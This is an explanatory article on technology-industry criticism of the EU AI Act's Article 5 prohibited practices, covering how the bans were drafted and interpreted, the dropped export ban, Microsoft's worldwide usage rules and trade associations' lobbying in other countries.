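# Technology industry criticism of the EU AI Act's prohibited practices and their spread abroad

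## The Article 5 bans and the groups that criticise them

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is a European Union law on the sale and use of AI systems. EU lawmakers signed it in June 2024. Madiega (2024), in *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, describes it as the first binding law in the world to regulate AI across all sectors. Most of the Act sets conditions under which companies may sell or use AI, but Article 5 prohibits a short list of practices outright.

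Technology companies and their trade associations have objected that the wording of these bans includes legitimate products, and some have opposed adopting the bans outside Europe. Both objections depend on what each ban covers and what the objecting companies sell.

### How the Act sorts AI

The Act takes what its drafters call a risk-based approach, placing heavier duties on more dangerous uses. A 2026 document from the Council of the European Union, where national governments negotiate EU laws, lists four categories: unacceptable risk, high risk, transparency risk, and minimal or no risk.

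Article 5 bans AI practices in the unacceptable-risk category. High-risk systems are legal, but the companies that provide them and the organisations that use them have duties. These systems include AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, and AI for listed uses in eight sensitive areas, including hiring and credit decisions. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must manage its risks, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. Deployers, the organisations that use the system in their work, have separate duties.

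Transparency duties are lighter. A company that runs a chatbot must tell people they are dealing with a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must generally label it. Everything else falls into the lowest category, where the Act adds very few obligations. The European Commission's December 2023 announcement, *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*, puts the vast majority of AI systems in this category, including spam filters and recommender systems.

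A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Their developers must document the models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks.

Article 5 bans practices, so the same software can be legal in one setting and illegal in another. A shop that uses a camera system to read its customers' moods is running a high-risk system, but it breaks Article 5 if it uses the same cameras to read its staff's moods.

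### The eight original bans

For most of the listed practices, Article 5 forbids placing a system on the market, putting it into service or using it, so it applies to sellers as well as users. The original text, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, contains eight bans. Most of the examples below are hypothetical.

1. Manipulation. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to. An example is a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to talk a pensioner out of her savings.
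2. Exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again with distorted behaviour and significant harm as conditions. When the Commission announced its proposal in 2021, in a text that EUbusiness republished, it gave the example of a talking toy that encourages children to do dangerous things.
3. Social scoring. Nobody may use AI to rate people over time on their behaviour or personality if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. A welfare office that marks down applicants because of their leisure habits would be an example.
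4. Crime prediction from profiling alone, as when a police force flags a man as a likely burglar because of his age, address and personality traits. Software that helps officers assess a suspicion already based on verifiable facts remains legal.
5. Untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or from CCTV footage to build or enlarge a facial recognition database. A company that copies portraits in bulk from social networks and sells a face-search service falls under this ban.
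6. Emotion recognition at work and in education, for instance call-centre software that infers from an agent's voice whether she is irritated. The Act makes an exception for medical and safety reasons.
7. Biometric categorisation, which here means sorting individuals by their bodily data to work out their race, their sexual orientation or sex life, their political, religious or philosophical views, or whether they belong to a trade union. Software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is gay is an example. The ban leaves out the labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets.
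8. Live biometric identification by police in public places, such as station cameras that compare every passing face with a watch list.

The last ban has the longest list of exceptions. Police may use live identification to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. A court or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand, but in an emergency police may start first if they ask for approval within 24 hours. Each member state decides whether to allow these uses.

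Whether Article 5 bans a system depends on the conditions in each ban as well as its subject. A manipulative system is banned only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The bans on face scraping and workplace emotion recognition have no harm condition, so an employer who uses AI to infer employees' moods from their voices breaks the law even if no employee is harmed.

### From the 2021 proposal to the final law

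The list was shorter when the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. ALLAI's *AIA in-depth #2*, an analysis of that draft, counts three types of banned practice: distorting people's behaviour, social scoring by public authorities, and biometric identification for law enforcement. Unlike the industry, ALLAI complained that the manipulation ban covered too little, reaching only "a very rare and narrow set of practices".

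The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summarises that position, which contained a much longer list of bans. Parliament, the Council and the Commission then agreed on the final text in December 2023 in a trilogue, the closed negotiation that usually precedes an EU law.

| Practice | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
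|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Subliminal techniques | Also deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques | As Parliament proposed, in substance |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | Age, disability | Also personality traits, social or economic situation | Age, disability, social or economic situation |
| Social scoring | By public authorities | By anyone | By anyone |
| Crime prediction | No ban | Based on profiling, location or past offences | Only where based solely on profiling or personality |
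| Scraping of faces | No ban | Ban | Ban |
| Emotion recognition | No ban | Police, borders, work, education | Work and education, with medical and safety exceptions |
| Biometric categorisation | No ban | Many sensitive traits, including gender and citizenship | A shorter list of traits |
| Live biometric identification in public | Police use, with exceptions | All use | Police use, with exceptions |
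| Biometric identification from recordings | No ban | Ban, except for serious crimes with a judge's approval | No ban, but strict duties |

Parliament got most of the bans it wanted to add into the law, but in much narrower form. Governments kept considerable freedom for their police and border forces, which can still legally use emotion recognition at borders and search recorded footage afterwards. Private companies gained less from the negotiation. The Commission's draft had mainly restricted the state, since its bans on social scoring and live identification applied to public bodies. The final version also forbids private firms to score people in the prohibited ways, harvest faces for recognition databases or monitor their employees' emotions.

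### Dates and fines

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* gives in their current form. The bans applied first, from 2 February 2025. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the European Commission's non-binding interpretation of the bans, is dated two days later. The chapter on penalties did not apply until 2 August 2025, so for six months prohibited practices were unlawful but the Act's fines were not yet available. The rules for general-purpose models also apply from 2 August 2025, while the main duties for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

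Those late dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus. It also added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Under the amended Article 113, that ban applies from 2 December 2026.

Breaches of Article 5 carry the highest fines in the Act. The legal guide *Chapter II* gives the maximum as 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. For larger companies, the percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes 500 million euros, so a company with a turnover of 100 billion euros could be fined up to 7 billion. A large company therefore has reason to worry about even a small chance that a regulator will place one of its products under Article 5, especially since extra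 paperwork or safeguards cannot make a prohibited practice legal.

### Who the critics are

Three trade associations and a looser coalition of companies appear repeatedly in the debate. Their members and products suggest which bans could affect them, although a product can come close to a banned practice without violating the ban.

CCIA Europe is the Brussels arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which was founded in 1972 and has its main office in Washington. CCIA says its members employ more than 1.6 million people. Agence Europe's *CCIA Europe calls for temporary suspension of implementation of regulation* describes the members as large, mainly American digital companies and names Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. CCIA Europe (2026) announced in March that Airbnb had joined. These firms sell advertising, phones and cloud computing, and run online marketplaces. The bans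 on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities are the most relevant to their business, because advertising systems and social media feeds are meant to influence what people do. A marketplace that rates its users and excludes some of them has to consider the social scoring ban. Parliament had also wanted to class the recommender systems of major social media platforms as high-risk, but negotiators dropped the idea in the trilogue.

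DigitalEurope has a wider base. In a reply to Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, DigitalEurope (2026) said its members were 43 national associations and 120 companies, together representing more than 56,000 businesses. DigitalEurope's *Our corporate members* later put the number of companies at 134. The association rejects the label "Big Tech". It says that the large technology companies among its members are a small part of the whole, that every member has one vote and that every corporate member pays the same fee. Its members work in manufacturing, healthcare, energy, cybersecurity and software, among other fields. For many of them, the high-risk rules matter more than Article 5 because they build AI into machines and medical devices. The bans could still affect a maker of biometric security equipment, or a health technology firm whose emotion-sensing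 product an employer wants to use for purposes other than health or safety.

BSA, the Business Software Alliance, represents companies that sell software to other organisations. BSA's *Submission on the European Data Protection Board's Draft Guidelines on Scientific Research* (2026) lists 46 members, including Microsoft, OpenAI, SAP, Salesforce, Workday and Zoom. Microsoft is an especially important member. The Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), from the German parliament's lobby register, names it as the only contributor to supply more than 10% of the total. Of the four groups, BSA has the most obvious stake in the ban on workplace emotion recognition, because its members sell personnel software, video meetings and customer-service systems, all of which handle the words, faces or voices of people at work. Personnel software that scores employees on their conduct could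 also raise questions under the social scoring ban, and chatbot developers such as OpenAI have to consider the ban on manipulation. Other members' products have little to do with Article 5. BSA (2025) welcomed five new companies whose products included tax software and data backup.

The EU AI Champions Initiative is a coalition led by General Catalyst, an American investment firm. It started at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 with more than 60 European companies and now has over 110 supporting organisations. Tech Monitor names Airbus, Axa, BNP Paribas, Deutsche Bank, Siemens and Volkswagen among the participants, along with young AI companies such as Mistral AI, which develops language models, and Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators. Many of these firms buy AI, whether or not they also sell it. Banks and insurers rate customers, so they need to know where ordinary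 risk assessment ends and social scoring begins. The large employers in the coalition must also keep emotion recognition out of their offices and factories.

The groups' memberships overlap. Dassault Systèmes, a French maker of design software, belongs to BSA and signed the EU AI Champions Initiative's 2025 open letter. Siemens takes part in the initiative, and its software subsidiary is a member of BSA. BSA and CCIA also both signed DOT Europe's *AI Act*, a joint statement on the draft law. Counting signatures may therefore overstate how many separate companies are behind a criticism that several of these groups share.

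All four accept regulation of AI in principle, and the associations use the language of risk when they describe the rules they want. On the day of Parliament's vote in 2023, CCIA Europe asked in *AI Act* (2023) for a law confined to applications that pose a clear threat, and accused lawmakers in the headline of abandoning the risk-based approach. DigitalEurope prefers the more technical terms workability, legal certainty and proportionality. BSA joined the call for risk-based rules in the statement with CCIA. The EU AI Champions Initiative appeals to European industrial strength and sovereignty, and wrote in its 2025 letter that AI must "of course" be subject to regulation, provided the rules are simple and practical. The Act's own risk scale has bans at the top, so a group's support for risk-based rules does not show what it thinks of any particular ban.

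## The objection that the bans are vaguely worded

Critics of Article 5 complain that companies cannot tell what a ban covers and that it covers harmless products. These complaints are easy to confuse, but Commission guidance can resolve only the first, because it can clarify a ban's wording but not narrow its scope.

CCIA Europe published its position paper *Towards a balanced and future-proof AI Act* in July 2023, a month after Parliament's vote and before the trilogue ended. In the eleventh of the paper's twelve recommendations, the association argued that Parliament's longer list of bans would accidentally outlaw legitimate products. Its examples came from live biometric identification, biometric categorisation and workplace emotion recognition.

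Other associations showed less concern at the time. BSA's 2021 recommendations on the Act did not discuss the bans, which were still few. DigitalEurope said it could work with Parliament's 2023 text.

### Voice assistants

CCIA Europe objected that Parliament's ban on all live biometric identification in public places would prohibit voice-controlled virtual assistants. This was somewhat exaggerated even under the draft, because an assistant in a home is not in a publicly accessible place, and one that only turns speech into text does not identify anybody. The objection was stronger for a device in a shop or hotel lobby that recognises its users by their voices. CCIA Europe asked lawmakers to limit the ban to public authorities and to exempt systems that require the user's interaction and are not meant for surveillance.

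The final ban applies only to law enforcement. The Act also defines remote identification systems as those that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before an EU law's articles, exclude systems that only confirm a person's identity to unlock a device or give access to a service. A company that answers a customer's question is not enforcing the law, and someone who speaks to an assistant is actively involved, so the product falls outside the ban for both reasons.

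Lawmakers therefore met the objection, but with a different limit from the one CCIA Europe had proposed. The ban depends on the purpose of the identification, so it also covers a private firm that scans a crowd on behalf of the police. Voice technology has no general exemption either. The European Commission's guidelines list a microphone system that identifies speakers among the technologies that can count as remote identification.

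### Age checks and images of child abuse

Parliament's draft also banned systems that use biometric data to sort people by sensitive or protected characteristics. CCIA Europe replied that online services use such systems to estimate users' ages, which helps protect children and fight the spread of child sexual abuse material. It said the technology could also detect deepfakes, improve accessibility and reduce bias in datasets. It wanted lawmakers to drop the ban and rely on transparency duties, as the Commission and the Council had proposed.

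Lawmakers kept the ban but limited it to a list of traits, such as race, political opinions and sexual orientation. Age is not on the list, so a platform that estimates from a selfie whether a user is under 13 does not break the ban. Detecting a deepfake does not require inferring any listed trait.

The exception for labelling and filtering lawfully acquired datasets covers work on bias and much of the police work on abuse images. Recital 30 gives the example of sorting pictures by hair or eye colour. The European Commission says police may filter a suspected collection of abuse images by age, gender or scars to help identify victims, and sort images of abusers' hands by finger length or tattoos to find suspects.

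CCIA Europe thus lost the argument over whether to have a ban, but the ban does not cover its main examples. The boundary is less clear for race. The Commission treats software that claims to deduce race from a voice as prohibited, but not software that sorts people by skin colour. A developer could easily move from one to the other, and the Commission gives no test for when that has happened.

### The drowsy driver

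CCIA Europe wrote that Parliament had defined emotion recognition so broadly that the ban on its use in the workplace would entirely prohibit life-saving alarms that wake drivers who doze off at the wheel. It asked for an exemption for "physical and non-physical safety", or else for a shorter list of specific uses that the Act would treat as high-risk.

The ban on emotion recognition concerns the workplace, so it is unlikely to affect private motorists. It is harder to say whether it covers a haulage company that installs cameras in its lorries to watch the drivers' eyelids. The cab is a workplace, since the European Commission includes cars and mobile work sites in that term, and the images of the driver's face are biometric data. Whether the ban applies therefore depends on whether sleepiness is an emotion.

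Under Recital 18, a fatigue alarm does not count as emotion recognition. The recital lists happiness, anger and embarrassment among the emotions but excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It specifically mentions systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. The alarm therefore falls outside the ban without needing an exception. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but do not create rules of their own, so a company using the alarm might also want to rely on Article 5's exception for medical and safety reasons.

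The answer changes if the supplier adds a feature that tells the company when a driver is irritated or bored. The system now infers emotions, so the company must rely on the safety exception, which the Commission interprets narrowly. The exception covers threats to life and health, but not theft or fraud. The employer must consider less intrusive methods and show that the monitoring is strictly necessary. The Commission accepts measuring stress or boredom where poor concentration creates a specific danger, for example around hazardous machinery. A lorry driver's inattention would probably qualify, but using the same readings in the driver's annual appraisal would go beyond the exception.

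CCIA Europe got the protection it wanted for fatigue alarms. It did not get an exemption for non-physical safety, so a retailer cannot use theft prevention to justify reading its cashiers' emotions.

### The 2024 consultation

After the Act became law, the European Commission (2024) held a four-week consultation, ending on 11 December 2024, to gather practical examples for its guidelines from companies, public authorities, researchers and civil society. BSA (2024) asked the Commission to clarify the concepts of significant harm, social scoring and biometric categorisation, so that the bans would not accidentally affect advertising and personnel software. BSA's web page dates the submission 12 October, a month before the consultation opened. The most likely explanation is that someone misread 12/10, the American form of 10 December.

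CEPS, a Brussels think tank, analysed the replies as a whole in *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025), prepared under a contract with the Commission. The questionnaire had 88 questions, including some on the definition of AI and on the respondents themselves, and drew about 383 replies. Industry organisations and companies that provide or deploy AI made up 47.2% of respondents, civil society organisations 14.1% and ordinary citizens 5.74%. CEPS warned that industry was heavily over-represented. Microsoft took part, but CEPS groups the answers by theme, so its analysis does not show what Microsoft wanted changed in any particular ban.

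Respondents could choose which terms they wanted the Commission to clarify. For the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, 166 chose "significant harm", or about 43% of the total. When asked separately whether they had or knew of a specific AI system whose status under the ban was unclear, only 19.3% said yes. The table shows answers to the second question for six of the bans, with percentages calculated from CEPS's counts where it gave none.

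| Ban | Knew of an unclear case | Did not | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | 24% | 35% | 41% |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 19% | 36% | 44% |
| Social scoring | 22% | 33% | 45% |
| Crime prediction | 12% | 36% | 52% |
| Scraping of faces | 11% | 33% | 56% |
| Emotion recognition | 25% | 29% | 46% |

Many people who wanted clearer terms evidently had no particular product in mind, but a sizeable minority knew of unclear cases. Of the 211 respondents who answered the question on social scoring, 85 (40%) knew of one. For emotion recognition, the share was 46%. Respondents chose to take part, so these percentages cannot show how common such cases are among companies in general. They also predate the Commission's guidelines. heise online's *AI Act in practice*, an article about the new guidelines, likewise attributed operators' uncertainty to the law's undefined terms.

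### Manipulation and significant harm

Article 5 does not define "purposefully manipulative" techniques. The European Commission reads the phrase as covering techniques that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice. This reading is wider than ordinary English, where the phrase suggests that somebody means to manipulate. The ban does not require intent to harm, and it can apply when no human intended to manipulate, for example because a chatbot picked up manipulative tactics from its training data. The Commission does not count incidental manipulation if the company has taken suitable precautions.

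This interpretation has some basis in the article, which covers techniques that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. But a developer who relied only on the word "purposefully" could easily get the law wrong, so the critics are right about the drafting on this point.

The Commission was more helpful on lawful persuasion, which the ban does not cover. Personalised recommendations count as persuasion if the system is transparent and users can control it, but software that secretly reads shoppers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy counts as manipulation. Under Recital 29, common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Even subliminal techniques can be legal, for example in a language course whose students knowingly agree to them. A company that follows data protection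 and consumer law is more likely to comply with the ban, but is not guaranteed to.

"Significant harm" remains much harder to define. The Commission tells authorities to consider how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether the damage lasts or builds up over time. Serious injuries qualify, while bruises and temporary discomfort normally do not. There is no euro threshold for financial losses, and the Commission acknowledges that psychological harm is harder to measure.

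Companion chatbots show how much this leaves open. One of the Commission's examples of harm is an app that makes users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour. The Commission places outside the ban a companion app with a human-like design that keeps users engaged but is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. The two apps could launch with much the same features and differ in their effects on users, which the developer may not learn until later. The developer can reduce its legal risk by testing the app and building in safeguards, because the Commission considers whether a company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it.

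### Credit scores and other ratings

The ban on social scoring uses very broad concepts. The European Commission interprets "social behaviour" to include paying debts and obeying traffic rules, and a score to include a number, a ranking or a label. Much ordinary business scoring fits that description, but most of it stays legal because the ban applies only when the score leads to bad treatment that is out of context, unjustified or disproportionate.

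Lenders may therefore score applicants on their income, expenses and debts if they comply with consumer credit law. A credit agency breaks the ban if it uses unrelated personal characteristics to decide who gets a housing loan. An insurer also breaks it if it obtains customers' spending records from a bank and uses them to set life insurance premiums. But a car insurer may charge more when a tracking device shows that a customer speeds, as long as the increase is proportionate to the risk. Online shops may offer faster refunds to customers who rarely return goods. Passengers' ratings of a driver are also outside the ban, unless an AI system combines them with other information to classify the driver in a prohibited way.

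These examples answer most of BSA's concern about advertising. The Commission places targeted advertising outside the social scoring ban if it uses relevant data, complies with other EU laws and does not lead to disproportionate treatment such as exploitative pricing. The rules for personnel software are less clear. The Commission accepts that employers may evaluate staff for specific, lawful purposes, but they must still judge whether the data are relevant and the consequences fair. When an authority investigates, the provider and the deployer must show that their practice is legitimate, which is a real burden for a company whose product resembles none of the examples.

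### Emotion tracking at work

Some of the clearest answers in the guidelines went against the industry. The European Commission says a call centre may not track its employees' emotions through webcams or voice analysis, although it may analyse the voices of angry customers. It may use the technology to train staff only if the results are not shared with the personnel department and do not affect anyone's job. Employers may not use it in recruitment or to monitor a team's mood during video calls. The medical exception does not allow them to look for signs of burnout or depression.

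Whether the ban applies depends on the method as well as the purpose. The ban does not cover inferring emotions from the words of a written message, because the text is not biometric data, but it does cover inferring them from the way someone types. The Commission also recognises that providers of general-purpose systems may not know where their customers use an emotion-reading feature. It suggests that these providers exclude prohibited uses in their terms, and expects them to act when they learn of misuse.

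Suppliers of meeting and personnel software now have fairly precise answers on these points, so any objection they still have is to how much the ban covers.

Companies can fairly complain about a tension in the Commission's guidelines. The Commission writes that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the highest fines, but it wants "emotion" and "workplace" read broadly and the medical and safety exception read narrowly. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union could interpret the bans differently. In *Prohibited practices under the AI Act*, Evans and Nance, lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright, credit the Commission with "much-needed clarity" but also discuss questions that it left open.

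### Civil society's demand for clarity

Campaigners also wanted clearer wording, often so that the bans would cover more. In ARTICLE 19's January 2025 statement, *Human rights must be at the heart of the upcoming Commission guidelines*, they asked the Commission to confirm that the social scoring ban covers existing practices in European welfare and migration systems. They cited SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, as a seemingly simple tool that had devastating consequences for people's lives. The statement had 21 signatories, according to Agence Europe's *NGOs call on European Commission to prioritise fundamental rights*. They wanted no loopholes in the ban on face scraping, and complained that the Commission had given too little notice of the consultation and had not published draft guidelines.

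The European Commission has partly addressed this objection. It treats a welfare agency's use of a spouse's nationality or behaviour on social platforms to predict fraud as an example of prohibited social scoring. But authorities may consider refugees' conduct in camps when deciding on resettlement, if they follow migration law and treat people proportionately. The scraping ban does not cover face databases that companies built before it took effect, unless the companies use AI to expand them through further untargeted scraping. Data protection law still applies to those databases.

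Consultation respondents who asked for a clearer definition of social scoring may have included both banks that wanted their credit scores left alone and charities that wanted welfare algorithms banned. The totals in CEPS's analysis combine the two groups, so they do not measure support for the industry's position.

### Enforcement and over-blocking

National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 5, so whether the bans keep harmless products off the market depends partly on them. They can open a case themselves or act on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach. If a case has effects across borders, the authority must inform the European Commission and its counterparts in other member states. After a joint procedure, the Commission decides whether the practice is prohibited. The aim is to prevent a product from being legal in one country and illegal in another.

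If an authority ruled against a fatigue alarm or an ordinary credit score, that would be strong evidence for the industry's case. A company withdrawing a tool that tracks call-centre workers' emotions would not be, because lawmakers meant to stop that practice. Excessive caution is harder to detect, because when a company drops a lawful feature on its lawyers' advice, no authority issues a decision and the public may never hear about it.

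## The objection to spreading the bans beyond Europe

The Article 5 bans could spread abroad if EU law forbade European firms to export prohibited systems, if multinational companies chose to apply the bans to all their business, or if other governments copied them. CCIA Europe openly opposed an export ban. Microsoft wrote the bans into its own policies, and the trade associations' main requests to foreign governments have been about other kinds of AI rules.

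### Parliament's export ban

Article 2(1)(ca) of Parliament's 2023 position would have extended the Act to companies supplying prohibited systems outside the EU if the provider or distributor was located inside it. A French firm, for example, would have been barred from selling software that reads workers' emotions to employers in Singapore as well as in France.

In the last of its twelve recommendations to the trilogue negotiators, CCIA Europe asked them to drop the clause. It called limiting the spread of harmful AI "laudable and necessary" but objected to the method. Its concern was greater because Parliament had just lengthened the list of bans.

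CCIA Europe argued that the Act's legal basis did not allow export bans. Every EU law needs a basis in the treaties, and a comparison of the negotiating texts in Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) shows that the draft cited two articles. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the EU to harmonise national rules so that the single market works. Article 16 concerns personal data, and the Commission had relied on it only for the limits on live biometric identification by police. The objection was serious because software that a French firm sells in Singapore never enters the single market. Parliament could have answered that if some member states banned such exports and others allowed them, firms within the single market would compete on unequal terms. The clause never became law, so no court had to settle the point.

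The association also warned that an export ban could undermine the EU's trade commitments. It wanted any export controls to comply with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, but did not name a rule that the clause would break. WTO law has exceptions, including one for measures that protect public morals, so a conflict was possible but not certain. Lawmakers accepted the general principle elsewhere in the Act, where a recital in datenrecht.ch's copy of the adopted text calls for rules on high-risk systems to be consistent with the EU's trade commitments.

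CCIA Europe had a stronger argument when it complained that nobody had properly analysed the effects. Parliament had added the clause to a proposal that contained nothing like it. An assessment could have estimated how many European firms sold such systems abroad, and whether foreign competitors would take over their customers. If they did, the ban would reduce European firms' sales without protecting anyone. But CCIA Europe offered no figures of its own.

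Finally, the association argued that acting alone could prevent international coordination on shared priorities, such as machine-assisted healthcare and weather forecasting. This is the weakest part of its case, because neither field has much to do with Article 5 and the association did not explain why refusing to export social scoring software would stop governments from cooperating on weather forecasts.

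Perhaps the biggest practical difficulty, which CCIA Europe did not raise, is that an exporter would often have to know how a foreign customer planned to use a product, because Article 5 bans practices rather than products. For instance, the exporter of a mood-reading camera would have to know whether a shop planned to point it at customers or at staff. An exporter can limit use by contract but may struggle to check compliance from another continent.

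### Amnesty International's reply

Human rights groups considered the lawmakers' position inconsistent. In *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse*, Amnesty International's AI adviser, Mher Hakobyan, accused lawmakers of a "flagrant double-standard". He argued that they were debating which technologies posed an unacceptable risk to people in Europe while preparing to let European companies sell the same technologies abroad.

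Hakobyan said, for example, that China had used digital surveillance systems from French, Swedish and Dutch companies in its mass surveillance of Uyghurs and other predominantly Muslim groups, and that police in occupied East Jerusalem had used cameras made by a Dutch company.

These cases show that harmful exports from Europe are real, but an export ban tied to Article 5 might not have stopped them, because a camera alone is not a prohibited AI system. The ban's effect would also have depended on which list of prohibited practices the clause referred to. The final list has exceptions for live biometric identification by police, and it would have been unclear whether a foreign force could claim them without the European courts and authorities that must approve each use.

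### Where the final Act applies

In *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note written two weeks before the final deal, the presidency of the Council of the European Union, which negotiated for the member states, proposed deleting the clause. The deletion went through. In Amnesty International's *EU*, a statement on the deal, Hakobyan criticised lawmakers for failing to ban the export of systems that would be illegal in the EU, including social scoring systems.

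The adopted Act still applies to many companies outside Europe. Article 2, which Better Regulation reproduces, covers providers that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service there, wherever those providers are based. It also covers deployers established or located in the EU, and providers and deployers in other countries if the system's output is used in the EU. The Act therefore applies to an American company that sells emotion-tracking software to a Spanish call centre, and to an Indian contractor that analyses the voices of the call centre's staff on its own servers and sends the results to Spain.

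A French firm that sells AI software only to a customer in Singapore is outside the Act, as long as nobody uses the results in the EU. A French firm that uses such software on its own employees in Singapore may be covered, because Article 2 applies to deployers established in the EU and does not mention where they use the system.

Campaigners still want the export ban. European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other groups, including Amnesty, objected in *The AI Omnibus* (2026) that the new law added bans on sexual images but left companies free to export what they may not sell in the EU.

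### Microsoft's worldwide rules

A company can also carry the bans abroad voluntarily, and Microsoft has come close to doing so. Microsoft's *Innovate with AI while complying with the EU AI Act* says the company has put the prohibited practices into its company-wide Restricted Use Policy. The policy lists systems that staff may not develop, deploy or market, and they must consult it before starting work on an AI system. Microsoft does not explicitly say that the policy applies the EU's bans in every country, but it describes the Act's requirements as concerning the European market and mentions no such limit for the policy.

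In January 2025, Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote in *Innovating in line with the European Union's AI Act* that the company was also preparing guidance to keep its sales staff from marketing general-purpose AI for prohibited uses, and changing its contracts to bar customers from those uses.

The contract terms are the best evidence that the bans have a worldwide effect. Microsoft's 2025 code of conduct for its business AI services binds all customers, and the company says it designed the code to fit new regulations such as the AI Act. Several clauses follow Article 5 almost word for word, including those on exploiting vulnerabilities, predicting crime from profiling alone and scraping images of faces.

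Some clauses are stricter than the Act. The code forbids Microsoft's customers from inferring emotions from faces, movements or speech patterns in any setting, without the Act's exceptions for medical and safety reasons. A shop in Brazil that used Microsoft's services to read shoppers' moods would break its contract, although Article 5 allows shops to read shoppers' moods even in Belgium. The code also forbids anyone from identifying people in real time without their valid consent, while the Act's ban on live identification applies only to law enforcement.

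Not all of this is due to the Act. In May 2023, before Parliament had voted on its position, Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported that Microsoft had refused a Californian police department's request for live facial recognition on body-worn and dashboard cameras. Microsoft's policies are also easier to change than a law. In a submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the company explains that its Office of Responsible AI defines the restricted uses and updates them periodically. Microsoft alone decides whether a customer who breaks the code loses access to the service.

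Microsoft's complaint about the bans concerned developers' responsibility. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Asking EU for Clarity on AI Developer Responsibility* (2025) reported that the company wanted the EU to clarify what developers must do to stop their customers from breaking the new rules. A few weeks later, the Commission guidelines suggested that providers exclude prohibited uses in their terms, which Microsoft was already doing.

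### What the associations told other governments

Vietnam has come closest to copying the Article 5 bans, which gave any industry group that opposed exporting them good reason to object. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Vietnam*, the government's draft AI law of September 2025 prohibited harmful manipulation, large-scale biometric databases and emotion recognition at work and in education. It also prohibited live biometric identification by police without special legal authorisation.

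BSA commented on the draft in October. Its main requests, according to BSA's *Vietnam* (2025), were to focus the duties on high-risk systems, distinguish developers from deployers, drop requirements to store data in the country and give companies more time. None of these concerns the list of bans. After the law passed, BSA turned to the implementing rules. In February 2026 it discussed incident reports, a compulsory contact point in Vietnam and the labelling of AI-generated content, according to BSA's *Vietnam* (2026). In May it joined other associations, including the US Chamber of Commerce, in a letter to the prime minister, which BSA says asked him not to treat general-purpose AI as high or medium risk by default. The letter also proposed a phased start for new systems.

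The argument in Brazil has likewise centred on other matters. Bill 2338 would prohibit systems of excessive risk, according to AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023*. When a committee of jurists was preparing Brazil's AI legislation, BSA (2022) asked for rules and standards compatible with those of other countries. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank that advises on data policy, praised the bill's risk-based approach and its emphasis on companies' accountability in comments to the Senate (CIPL, 2024). The Senate approved the bill in December 2024, and The Rio Times describes payment for copyrighted training material as the most contentious issue since then. The technology industry has warned that the rules could drive AI model training out of the country.

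In the United States, BSA has supported state laws built around high-risk uses. In slides for a Colorado task force, BSA (2024) welcomed the state's AI Act because it focused on these uses, required impact assessments and let only the attorney general enforce it. Inside AI Policy reported that BSA would urge other states to adopt a consistent approach. Preferring high-risk rules leaves little room for outright bans, but it is not the same as campaigning against them.

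### Complaints to Washington

The associations can also ask the American government to press other countries to change their laws. In January 2026, CCIA (2026) announced that it had added a section on restrictive AI regulations to its comments for the US Trade Representative's annual report on intellectual property abroad. CCIA also attacked levies on links to news and quotas for streaming services in the same filing. Because the report is about intellectual property, the new section is more likely to concern matters such as copyright than emotion recognition or social scoring.

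CCIA submitted a list of 516 adopted or proposed digital measures in 61 countries for a broader report on trade barriers, which USTR (2026) published on 31 March. CCIA named the EU, South Korea, Brazil and Vietnam among the markets where such measures were spreading. The list covers many kinds of digital rules, so it is not evidence that CCIA wants Washington to fight the Article 5 bans.

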